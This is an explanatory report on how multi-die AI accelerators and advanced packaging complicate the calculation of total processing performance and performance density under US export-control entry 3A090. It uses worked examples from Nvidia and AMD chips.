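# How chiplets and advanced packaging complicate export-control classification of AI chips

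## How accelerators are built from several dies, and how US export rules classify them

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in training and running machine-learning models. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) of the US companies Nvidia and AMD. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to send the most powerful accelerators to China, and it later extended the requirement to dozens of other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

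Whether a chip needs an export licence depends largely on how much arithmetic it can do per second, both in total and per square millimetre of silicon. Both figures are fairly easy to work out for a single die, but today's leading accelerators consist of several dies, which may come from different factories and manufacturing processes.

### From design file to server

Production starts with a designer, such as AMD or Nvidia, that owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out the circuit and produce a design file, usually in GDSII format, that describes the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. The file goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs (the US rules say "front-end fabricator"). The largest foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. The foundry prints the pattern many times on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, each with its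 own copy of the circuit.

A bare die is fragile, and its contacts are too fine for an ordinary circuit board. It therefore goes into a package, which holds one or more dies and spreads their connections out to a spacing the board can use. Some foundries do the packaging themselves. Otherwise, an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT) does it. The finished package then goes onto a circuit board, often next to other accelerators, and a server maker builds the board into a machine with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. People in the industry call both the bare die and the finished package a "chip", which causes problems only when a regulation treats the two differently.

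Even a single designer can use different packaging firms for different products. Wilcox (2026) describes in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* how AMD designs the MI300X accelerator and TSMC packages it. For its core processor lines, AMD relies heavily on Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese OSAT. In 2016, Tongfu affiliates paid about $371 million for 85% of AMD's two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the resulting joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, and Wilcox sees no other supplier that could take on the volume.

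### Why designers split a processor into chiplets

A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer through a mask, or reticle, one rectangular field at a time. The largest field on a standard machine is 26 by 33 millimetres, so no ordinary die can exceed about 858 square millimetres, which is called the reticle limit. A designer who wants more silicon in one product has to use more than one die. A die designed to work with others in the same package is called a chiplet.

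Small dies also waste less silicon. Losses from manufacturing defects grow faster than in proportion to a die's area, as Jin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Mozart*, note. A simple textbook model gives a sense of the scale. Suppose defects land at random, on average one for every 1,000 square millimetres. About 45% of 800-square-millimetre dies would then have no defect, against about 90% of dies one eighth that size. The maker can test the small dies and discard the bad ones before assembly, so it loses roughly a tenth of its silicon instead of more than half. (In practice makers save many flawed large dies by switching off the damaged part, which will matter later for the question of how fast a die "is".)

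Splitting a processor into several dies lets the designer choose a different process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, for each function. Nodes have names such as 7 nm, but the number no longer corresponds to any measured length. Arithmetic circuits gain much more from a newer node than the circuits that send signals off the die, so it can make sense to leave the latter on an older, cheaper node. At about 16 nm and below, foundries generally use non-planar transistors, in which the gate that switches the current wraps around a raised channel instead of lying flat on top of it. Under the US rules, this difference in transistor shape determines which silicon counts.

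Reusing chiplets also lets a firm spread design costs over several products. Jin and colleagues estimate that designing a custom 5 nm chip often costs more than $100 million. They add that splitting a die leaves more room for connections to memory, which sit along its edges. Cutting one square die into four smaller squares doubles the total edge length without adding silicon.

Splitting a processor into several dies also means that signals which once stayed within one die have to cross the package. The links that carry them take up area and constrain where each die can go, so the best way to divide a design is not obvious. *NOP GENERATOR* (Zhang and Shen, 2026) presents software that searches for the best division and tests it on seven designs modelled on commercial processors and accelerators. At a volume of one million units, the packages it found cost on average 26.9% less than the manual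 reference designs. These costs are modelled, not measured on real products, but they suggest that designers have considerable freedom in how they divide a chip. Much the same computing power can come from one large die or many small ones, and an export control based only on the individual die would treat the two very differently.

### Side by side and stacked

Advanced packaging methods join dies with connections far denser than those of a circuit board. In 2.5D packaging, the dies sit side by side on a shared layer that carries the wiring between them. That layer may be an interposer, a sheet of silicon under all the dies, or the package may have small silicon bridges only where two dies meet. In 3D packaging, one die sits on top of another, and the connections between them are vertical and short.

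The MI300X uses both methods. According to Zhang and Shen, eight compute dies do the arithmetic and sit on top of four input/output dies, which handle traffic between the compute dies, the memory and the outside world. A silicon interposer lies under the input/output dies. The package also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. AMD sells the whole assembly as one accelerator.

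### What it means to classify an item

Classifying an item means finding the entry that describes it on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of controlled goods, software and technology. Each entry has a code, such as 3A090 for advanced computing chips, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Computers and assemblies that contain such chips fall under a parallel entry, 4A090. The exporter normally classifies the item and bears the consequences of any error.

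The entry tells the exporter which destinations require a licence, but it does not settle whether a sale can go ahead. BIS decides on each application under a policy that can change while the entry stays the same. In January 2026, for instance, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, though the H200 remained a controlled chip.

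The current list of destinations that require a licence dates from 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule ended a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had adopted in January 2025 but never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced computing items now need a licence for three of BIS's country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions.

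A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence for these chips wherever it takes delivery. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the BIS guidance confirming this. A Chinese firm therefore needs a licence for chips delivered to its data centre in Germany, as it would for one in Shanghai, though BIS may review the two applications differently. The November rule also covers data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to such companies.

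### Why a number, and which numbers

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the current rules, BIS justified controlling these chips by citing China's military modernisation and the contribution of advanced computing to data processing and analysis. Computer controls had long used a numerical test, though neither reason requires one. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS replaced a performance formula that was more than a decade old with a new one, to follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses.

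A numerical threshold has practical advantages. An exporter can usually work out a chip's figure from its datasheet. The same threshold applies to every manufacturer, to future products and to different types of chip. 3A090, for example, covers graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors, reprogrammable chips and custom circuits. But designers can keep their chips under a published threshold, as Nvidia legally did after the 2022 rule.

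The rules now classify chips mainly by two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is, roughly, peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800. Performance density (PD) is TPP divided by the area of certain dies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested why the October 2023 rules added PD. Officials may have worried that Chinese firms would train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips. Lowering the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 would have addressed that, but it would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. PD helps separate newer chips from older ones because it is a rough indicator of how modern a chip is. CSET is inferring officials'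 motives, but its explanation fits the thresholds well.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | PD |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

The figures come from the entry's text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November 2026 rule includes destinations, data-centre use and the treatment of foundries and packagers, but no new performance threshold.

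A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 falls under paragraph a if the area that counts is about 507 square millimetres or less. It falls under paragraph b if that area is larger but no more than 1,875 square millimetres, and under neither paragraph if it is larger still. Because 1,875 square millimetres is more than twice the reticle limit, only a package with at least three dies could reach it.

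The distinction matters commercially because data-centre chips under paragraph b, but not paragraph a, can qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. CSET explained in 2023 that exporters using the exception for China and other arms-embargoed countries had to apply to BIS at least 25 days before shipment, instead of seeking a full licence. Chips that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres fall outside both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800, and may use the same exception if it is higher. CSET gave Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card as an example of the higher-TPP case.

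### Four questions that several dies raise

BIS defines TPP as a total over all the processing units on an "integrated circuit", so the total depends on what counts as one integrated circuit. A package holding eight chiplets with a TPP of 1,000 each would have a TPP of 8,000, although each chiplet alone would fall below every threshold in the table. CSET reads the term broadly enough to include several separate packages bonded to one circuit board.

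The die area used to calculate performance density (PD) includes only logic dies made on a process with non-planar transistors. In a package like the MI300X, where compute dies sit on input/output dies that sit on an interposer, this area differs from the package's footprint. It can also change if the designer moves a function to another process node.

A die's TPP can differ from that of the finished package, so its classification may depend on when it is judged. The die's TPP is lower if the package will hold several dies, and it may be higher if the die will be packaged alone, because makers often disable part of the circuit during testing and packaging. According to CSET, foundries have no technology for determining TPP or PD from a customer's design file and rely mainly on what the customer tells them. BIS has responded by presuming that certain advanced dies held by foundries and OSATs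 fall under 3A090.a. In some cases, these firms can rebut the presumption by estimating the number of transistors in the finished package.

An accelerator may combine an American design, dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and travel from a packaging plant in Malaysia to a customer in Brazil without entering the United States. BIS can still regulate such goods, mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made items that depend on US technology, software or equipment. The rule can also cover designs. For example, a company headquartered in China that uses US design software to lay out a chip above the thresholds needs a US licence to send the file to a foundry in Taiwan.

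## Adding up computing performance across dies, packages and boards

The technical notes to 3A090 define a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over its processing units. The result depends on which published speed is used and on what counts as one integrated circuit.

### The terms of the formula

MacTOPS is the peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C), and matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these steps. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, notes that some people count a multiply-accumulate as one operation and others as two, so the same hardware can have two different ratings. The factor of 2 follows the usual datasheet practice of counting two, so an exporter can normally multiply the advertised operations per second by the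 bit length alone.

The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication, so it is 16 for the many accelerators that multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits. Weighting by bit length offsets the higher operation counts that come from using shorter numbers. Hardware that handles 16-bit numbers can often handle twice as many 8-bit ones, which doubles the operations per second but leaves TPP unchanged. The correction is rough, because one 16-bit multiplier counts the same as eight 2-bit multipliers but needs far more circuitry.

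When number formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts. The main AI formats give the same TPP on most chips, but not on AMD's MI355X. AMD lists about 5,030 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 40,300. The chip processes 6-bit numbers twice as fast, at about 10,070 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of about 60,400.

The rate must also be the one for dense matrices, without the speedup some accelerators get from skipping zeros. On Nvidia's chips, the peak rate doubles if two of every four neighbouring values are zero, and Nvidia often advertises the doubled figure. Its H200 datasheet gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second "with sparsity". The dense rate is half that, so the H200's TPP is about 15,800, not 31,700. The difference matters for licensing because the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2026) January rule on case-by-case review for China covers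 only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. An exporter who used the advertised figure would wrongly place the H200 above the TPP limit.

Finally, the rate is a theoretical maximum, which the Bureau of Industry and Security assumes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its product literature. It is not reduced to account for time spent waiting for data. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *A Guide to AI TOPS and NPU Performance Metrics* warns that a high rating does not guarantee good performance in practice. TPP is also a poor guide to how long a training run will take. But a measured speed would depend on the software and on who ran the test, while two exporters using the theoretical peak from the same datasheet should get the same result.

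### From one die to eight

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a single processor die with 108 active processor blocks. Each block can complete 1,024 16-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, at up to 1.41 billion cycles a second. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the peak is about 312 trillion operations a second, the figure on Nvidia's datasheet. Multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of 4,992, which is 4% above the threshold of 4,800. The 8-bit rate of 624 trillion operations a second gives the same TPP (624 × 8).

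AMD lists 1,307.4 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second for the whole MI300X, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900, or about 2,600 for each of its eight compute dies. The input/output dies and the memory add nothing because they do no multiply-accumulate work.

Nvidia's B200 joins two large dies. The datasheet for the eight-GPU B200 system lists 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, which works out to 4,500 trillion dense operations a second per GPU and a TPP of 36,000. Nvidia also sells a faster version of the same pair of dies in its GB200 product, with a TPP of about 40,000. So the TPP of a given set of dies depends on how fast the maker decides to run them.

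| Product | Dies that compute | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | TPP per compute die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1 | 312 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| AMD MI250X | 2 | 383 | 6,128 | 3,064 |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 1,307 | 20,900 | 2,600 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 18,000 |

Adding the dies together changes the result for the 2021 MI250X, because neither die reaches 4,800 alone but the pair does. The MI250X appears to software as two separate GPUs and the B200 as one, but this does not affect the calculation.

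A more extreme design would use four chiplets with a TPP of 1,500 each. The lowest TPP threshold in 3A090.a and .b is 1,600, so a chiplet sold alone would fall under neither paragraph, whatever its area. A package containing all four would have a TPP of 6,000 and fall under 3A090.a, whatever its performance density. Adding the TPPs assumes that every chiplet runs at full speed all the time. A package whose dies exchange data slowly therefore has the same TPP as a single die with the same arithmetic units, although it may be much slower on real work.

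The notes are ambiguous about packages that mix different kinds of chiplet. Suppose one die has a TPP of 2,400 on 8-bit numbers and 1,200 on 64-bit numbers, and another has 600 and 2,500. Adding the dies' TPP separately for each format gives totals of 3,000 and 3,700, both below 4,800. Adding each die's highest TPP, regardless of format, gives 4,900. The instruction to add up the TPP of each processing unit could support the second method. The instruction to use the highest value where a circuit supports several bit lengths fits the first method better, as does CSET's summary, which calculates a result for each format and takes the highest. The two methods agree for accelerators with eight identical compute dies.

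### Where an integrated circuit ends

According to CSET, exporters should calculate TPP at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board, as has been the case since the first rule in October 2022. Four separately packaged chips soldered to one card, each with a TPP of 1,500, would then count as 6,000, the same as four such chiplets in one package.

3A090 refers to a list of examples of integrated circuits under another entry, 3A001, rather than defining the term itself. The list includes multichip and three-dimensional circuits as well as single dies. The EAR describe a multichip integrated circuit as two or more single-die circuits bonded to a common substrate, meaning a base that carries components and often their wiring. An interposer or the base of a package is clearly a substrate in this sense, and CSET interprets the term to include a printed circuit board as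 well.

CSET's reading is less secure for boards than for packages. The EAR have a separate term, "electronic assembly", for connected components that perform a function and can be replaced as a unit. A card with four packaged chips fits that description too. If the card is only an assembly, none of its four circuits is controlled. CSET's reading avoids that result and fits the policy, but an exporter with such a card would have good reason to ask BIS for a formal classification before shipping it.

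Many large accelerators are removable, which raises a further difficulty. Nvidia sells the H200 as a module with its own small circuit board, and server makers commonly plug eight modules into a larger baseboard. Eight H200s have a combined TPP of about 127,000. If the sum covered the whole baseboard, the usual form in which customers buy the H200 would have about six times the January ceiling of 21,000, even though the January rule gives the H200 as an example of a chip below that ceiling. Summing only within each module fits the rule better. It also fits the word "bonded", which describes soldered chips more naturally than modules in connectors. The choice does not affect whether an H200 is controlled, since one module is far above 4,800, but it would matter for a baseboard filled with weak modules.

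### Four boards in a server, and a rack

If each of the four chips has its own board in the same server instead of sharing a card, the server's total is still 6,000, but no board exceeds 1,500.

According to a Bureau of Industry and Security note to 3A090, a computer falls under 4A090, the entry for computers, only if it contains an integrated circuit that meets the 3A090 parameters. Combining any number of non-qualifying chips therefore does not bring a server under 4A090, although a single qualifying chip does. The same test applies to the ".z" paragraphs that the bureau added to nine other entries in October 2023. These cover products that already belong elsewhere on the list, such as servers with controlled encryption, and that also contain an advanced chip.

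Joining the boards with very fast links does not make them count as one circuit. The 2022 rule had a test for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, but BIS removed it in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed products around it. Since then, no part of the 3A090 test for processors has depended on communication speed. Two chips on one card can count as one circuit even if the link between them is much slower than the link between two separate boards.

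BIS does use server-wide totals for other purposes. As of August 2026, licence applicants had to report an aggregate TPP for each export item, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. This is the sum of the TPP of every integrated circuit in the item, so a server with eight B200s would have an aggregate TPP of 288,000. Officials can use this figure to see how much computing power a licence would release, but it has no bearing on whether the server needs one. The instruction may not last, because the same passage refers to national TPP allocations, which came from the January 2025 rule that BIS has since rescinded.

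An older entry, 4A003, does add up the performance of the processors in a computer, using the formula BIS adopted in 2006. But that formula counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. AI work mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a designer can leave out most of the 64-bit hardware with little loss to AI customers.

The supercomputer end-use rule can cover even chips that meet none of the 3A090 thresholds. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that certain items are going into a supercomputer in Macau or a country in Group D:5. The October 2023 rule extended it from China and Macau to the rest of that group. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of about 400 racks.

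If each board with a TPP of 1,500 also performed 30 trillion 32-bit operations a second, it would take about 6,700 boards to make a supercomputer, and a single server or rack would fall far short. If the chips had less 32-bit hardware, it would take even more boards. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows about the destination, and that knowledge is harder to establish when ordinary servers are sold through a distributor than when the buyer is a named national laboratory.

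The data-centre control that BIS adopted in November 2026 does not fill this gap either. Morrison Foerster report that it covers only items already under 3A090, 4A090 or the related .z paragraphs, and that it applies above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, which about 333 B200s would reach.

A maker can therefore avoid the chip thresholds by spreading weak processors over many boards. Matching the TPP of one B200 would take 24 boards with a TPP of 1,500 each. Every board would need its own memory and power supply, and signals would have to travel between boards instead of across a package. This would be a poor option for most buyers with a choice, but a buyer who cannot get a licence for anything better may still accept it, especially for running models small enough to fit on one board.

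### How the figure changes during production

CSET notes that a die's TPP can change between the foundry and the finished package. The full A100 design has 128 processor blocks, but the finished product uses 108. If all 128 ran at the same clock speed as the finished chip, the bare die would have a TPP of about 5,900, compared with 4,992 for the finished chip.

In a package with several compute dies, the total rises instead. Each MI300X compute die has 40 compute units, of which AMD enables 38. At the product's clock speed, a bare die with all 40 units working would have a TPP of about 2,750. With 38 units, the TPP is about 2,600 per die, or about 20,900 for the package's eight compute dies.

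Disabled units can affect how an export is reviewed even when a product's TPP is this far above 4,800. The MI300X has 304 of its 320 units enabled, which puts its TPP just below the ceiling for case-by-case review. With all 320 enabled, its TPP would be about 22,000, above the ceiling. BIS names AMD's later MI325X, which has the same peak computing rates, as a chip that meets the limit.

A foundry that ships untested wafers to a packager often cannot know the final computing performance figure. Defects show up only in testing, the designer may sell one die design as several products, and the foundry may not know how many dies will share a package.

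Designers can also disable units on purpose to stay below a threshold. Switching off five more of the A100's 108 blocks, or lowering its clock speed by a little under 5%, would reduce its TPP to about 4,760. The chip would then fall below the 4,800 threshold, but the tests that combine TPP with density would still apply. According to CSET, after the October 2022 controls, designers disabled computing cores and links between chips to make weaker versions for China.

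How the maker disables a unit may also matter. CSET gives the example of Intel, which disabled a set of instructions in its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first through microcode, a form of low-level software, and later by physically fusing off the circuits. Because BIS asks for the highest rate theoretically possible, a software lock that a customer could undo arguably leaves that rate unchanged, while fusing off the circuits lowers it permanently.

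### Ordinary processors that cross the thresholds

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and most of its programs. In an AI server, one CPU often coordinates four or more accelerators. CSET believes BIS probably did not mean to control CPUs with 3A090. The entry lists many kinds of chip but not general-purpose processors, which BIS did name in a separate, broader anti-terrorism control that it updated at the same time. But the word "include" introduces the list in 3A090, so the list is not exhaustive, and a CPU that meets the thresholds is controlled even if BIS did not intend it.

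CSET reviewed more than 900 AI chip products and found several CPUs in this position. Tesla's D1, which CSET classes as a CPU, and three models of Tachyum's Prodigy appeared to need a full licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors appeared to qualify for the Notified Advanced Computing exception, which has a shorter procedure.

CPU designers have added circuits that multiply matrices inside each core. Moving data between a CPU and a separate accelerator adds a delay that users notice when they wait for a model to answer, and code that uses both is harder to write. CSET reports that Alibaba Cloud was advertising Intel's fifth-generation Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and that the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for some applications. To the researchers' knowledge, customers mainly used these CPUs to run existing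 models, not to train new ones.

CPU makers seldom publish operations per second, so CSET usually had to calculate them. It multiplied the operations each core performs per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Choosing the clock speed is difficult because a CPU has a guaranteed base speed and a higher boost speed that depends on cooling and workload. CSET used the boost speed for all cores running together where Intel published it, and the base speed otherwise.

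The choice of clock speed can decide the classification. For example, a processor might have two dies of 32 cores each, a layout similar to that of Intel's largest fifth-generation Xeons, with each core performing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, the peak for Intel's matrix circuits. Its TPP would be about 1,990 at a base speed of 1.9 GHz and about 3,040 at a boost speed of 2.9 GHz. If the two dies together have 1,500 square millimetres of area that counts towards density, the processor falls under 3A090.b at the boost speed and outside 3A090 at the base speed. Adding the dies together also matters, because one die alone would have a TPP of about 1,520 even at the boost speed, below every threshold.

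The wording of the notes favours the boost speed because it specifies the maximum. It is still unclear which maximum applies, as users can run some CPUs faster than the advertised boost speed. CSET used advertised speeds and recommended that BIS publish a standard method for CPUs.

CSET was less definite on whether BIS should exempt CPUs. An exemption would give China more chips for running models, and might free some of its scarce AI accelerators for training. Keeping CPUs under control has costs for US firms. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China, and CSET expected Chinese buyers who feared losing access to turn to domestic designers such as Loongson and HiSilicon. It also expected that Intel and AMD could quite easily make versions for China by disabling the matrix circuits. If they did, the control would remove the feature that makes these CPUs useful for AI while letting other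 CPU sales continue, which is close to what BIS seems to have wanted.

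## Performance density and which silicon area counts

An A100 cut down from 108 processor blocks to 103 would have a TPP of about 4,760, just under the threshold of 4,800. To find out whether it still falls under 3A090, an exporter has to divide the TPP by the die area, about 826 square millimetres, which gives a performance density (PD) of about 5.8. That is slightly below the 5.92 that would keep the chip in paragraph a but far above the 1.6 minimum for paragraph b, so the chip moves to paragraph b and may qualify for the Notified Advanced Computing exception.

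The A100 has a single processor die, so the area to use is clear. Other packages hold memory, an interposer, and a dozen logic dies made on different processes, some stacked on others. Leaving one kind of die out of the area can more than double the performance density.

### How BIS defines the area

The regulation defines PD as TPP divided by "applicable die area", measured in square millimetres. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) quotes the definition, under which the area "includes all die area of logic dies" made on a process with non-planar transistors. Memory dies therefore don't count, and logic dies usually count only if their process is 16 nm or newer. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes made in November 2026 includes none to this definition.

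Shorter definitions of performance density (PD) are common. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), for instance, describes PD as the ratio of TPP to a chip's die area. That definition is sufficient for a product with one modern logic die, but an exporter with a multi-die package also needs to know which dies to measure.

It was unclear at first whether caches counted towards the area. Caches are made of static random-access memory (SRAM), fast memory that sits on the same die as the arithmetic circuits and takes up much of a modern processor, and a reader could take "logic" to exclude it. According to CSET, Assistant Secretary of Commerce Thea Rozman Kendler clarified at a briefing on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the rule took effect, that exporters should count the entire area of a non-planar logic die, including caches, but not separate memory stacks.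 Counting caches helps exporters because a larger area gives a lower PD.

The FAQ, dated 29 December 2023, put this in writing and added detail. In a package of chiplets, exporters count the area of each non-planar logic chiplet and exclude the planar ones. If one logic die sits on top of another, they count the area of both. They exclude all the area of high-bandwidth memory, which, from the FAQ's wording, seems to include the logic die at the bottom of each stack. When asked about a single die with both planar and non-planar transistors, BIS replied that it knew of no such die and would respond to concrete examples.

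It is harder to say whether the area of a separate die that holds only SRAM should count. AMD stacks such dies on some of its CPUs to enlarge the cache, and TSMC makes them on a non-planar process. BIS excludes high-bandwidth memory because it is memory, not logic, and that reason would exclude an SRAM die too. But the same cache would count if AMD had put it on the processor die, where it would do the same job. If SRAM dies were excluded, a designer who moved 300 square millimetres of cache off logic dies totalling 900 square millimetres could raise the PD by half without changing the chip's speed.

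An exporter with a product like this cannot rely solely on its own reading of the FAQ. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) says that BIS's FAQs are informative but not binding, and advises companies to confirm an interpretation by applying for a licence or requesting an advisory opinion. An advisory opinion gives BIS's official position but does not bind the agency either.

PD is also harder to look up than TPP. Makers print operations per second on datasheets because customers want the figure, but few customers ask about die area. In its 2023 review, CSET could not find the area of some chips, so it could not calculate their PD. A company that wants to use the Notified Advanced Computing exception has to give BIS the chip's PD. If it did not design the chip and does not know the PD, it can authorise BIS to ask the designer, although BIS expects to have the number already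 in most cases. This helps a reseller that is already filing a notification more than one that is still working out whether its product is controlled.

### What density stands in for

Performance density can indicate how modern a chip is because, as CSET explains, better designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations per second into a given area. This usually improves energy efficiency and lowers the cost of training a large model. Nvidia's data-centre chips show the trend clearly because the largest dies have stayed about the same size since 2017.

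| Chip | Year | Process | TPP | Die area (mm²) | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 340 | 610 | 0.6 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4 nm | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 |

The performance density threshold of 5.92 is just below the A100's density. The V100 falls outside both paragraphs because its TPP is below 2,400 and its performance density is below 3.2. CSET thought officials intended to exclude discontinued data-centre chips in this way.

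PD is a loose proxy for how advanced the manufacturing process is, though, because it also depends on how much of the die the designer gives to AI arithmetic. PD rose more than fourfold between Nvidia's P100 and V100, even though the V100's 12 nm TSMC process is a modest refinement of the P100's 16 nm one. Most of the gain came from circuits Nvidia added specifically for multiplying matrices.

PD does not track energy efficiency very closely either. From the V100 to the H100, PD rose about eightfold, while TPP per watt of rated power rose a little over threefold. Lowering a chip's clock speed and voltage usually reduces the energy used per operation, but it also lowers PD because the same area does less work per second.

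The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the October 2023 rule that it added PD to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip with a larger number of smaller data-centre chips. A density test works better against this workaround than a limit on total performance. If Nvidia divided the H100's circuits equally among eight separate chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,980 and the same PD of 19.4. All eight would fall below the 4,800 TPP threshold, but paragraph a.2 would still cover them. The density tests would not cover the chips if Nvidia made ten, because each would have a TPP of about 1,580 and no density test in 3A090 applies below 1,600.

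A fixed density threshold also covers more kinds of chip as manufacturing improves. A mid-range gaming processor made on a new process can easily have a higher PD than the A100. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres so that the thresholds do not catch more of them over time.

### The MI300X and the process of its base dies

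Joining two identical dies in one package leaves PD unchanged, because TPP and area both double. PD is less straightforward when the dies do different jobs, as in AMD's MI300X.

AMD has TSMC make the eight compute dies on a 5 nm process and the four input/output dies beneath them on a 6 nm one. The commonly reported areas are about 115 square millimetres for each compute die and about 370 for each input/output die. Both processes use non-planar transistors, and the input/output dies are plainly logic, with memory controllers, links and a large cache. All twelve dies therefore count:

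8 × 115 + 4 × 370 = 2,400 square millimetres

With a TPP of about 20,900, the PD is about 8.7. The interposer doesn't add to the counted area because it has wiring but no transistors, and the memory stacks don't add to it either. The counted area is still much larger than the roughly 1,480 square millimetres the logic takes up in the package, because the compute dies sit on top of other dies and both levels count.

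If only the compute dies counted, the area would be 920 square millimetres and the PD about 22.7, higher than the H100's. The gap between 8.7 and 22.7 is far larger than any plausible error in the reported areas would produce. If both areas were off by 10%, the lower figure would be between about 7.9 and 9.7.

AMD would also get the higher figure by moving the input/output dies to an older, planar process such as 28 nm. The cache and memory controllers would take up more space and use more power, and the arithmetic would be no faster. But the area of those dies would no longer count, so the worse product would have a performance density more than two and a half times as high.

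None of this affects the MI300X itself, which falls under paragraph a.1 at any PD because its TPP is above 4,800. For a slower version, the choice of process could decide the outcome. With 55 of the MI300X's 304 compute units enabled, the package would have a TPP of about 3,780 and a PD of about 1.58, just under the 1.6 threshold, so it would fall outside 3A090. If the input/output dies were planar, the same package would have a PD of about 4.1 and fall under paragraph b.

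A designer who wants a low PD thus has a reason to avoid planar silicon, but not to pay for the newest process, because a square millimetre of 16 nm logic counts as much as one of 3 nm logic. The cheapest way to add counted area is usually to put the memory controllers, links and cache on large dies made with an early non-planar process. Many designers would put them on an older process anyway to save money.

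### How much silicon it takes to stay outside 3A090

A data-centre chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 stays outside 3A090 only if its PD is below 1.6. A chip just under the upper limit therefore needs about 3,000 square millimetres of counted silicon (4,800 ÷ 1.6). For a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, the PD only has to be below 3.2.

| TPP | PD must be below | Counted area must exceed (mm²) | Fewest dies within the reticle limit |
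|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 3.2 | 500 | 1 |
| 2,399 | 3.2 | 750 | 1 |
| 2,400 | 1.6 | 1,500 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 1.6 | 1,875 | 3 |
| 4,000 | 1.6 | 2,500 | 3 |
| 4,799 | 1.6 | 3,000 | 4 |

The die area a data-centre chip needs to stay outside 3A090 doubles at a TPP of 2,400, from 750 square millimetres to 1,500. The larger area exceeds the reticle limit for a single die, so a chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more can stay outside 3A090 only if it uses several dies. Nvidia's H20 for China, which has a single die the size of the H100's, is just below that threshold, with a TPP of about 2,370.

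A second A100 die would add little performance to a package that had to stay outside 3A090. Each of the A100's processor blocks contributes about 46 to the TPP. On one die, Nvidia could enable 51 blocks and stay outside 3A090, with a TPP of about 2,360 and a PD of about 2.9. A package with two such dies would have the same PD but a TPP of about 4,710, so it would fall under paragraph b even though neither die does alone. To keep the package uncontrolled, Nvidia could enable only 57 blocks across both dies, six more than on one die.

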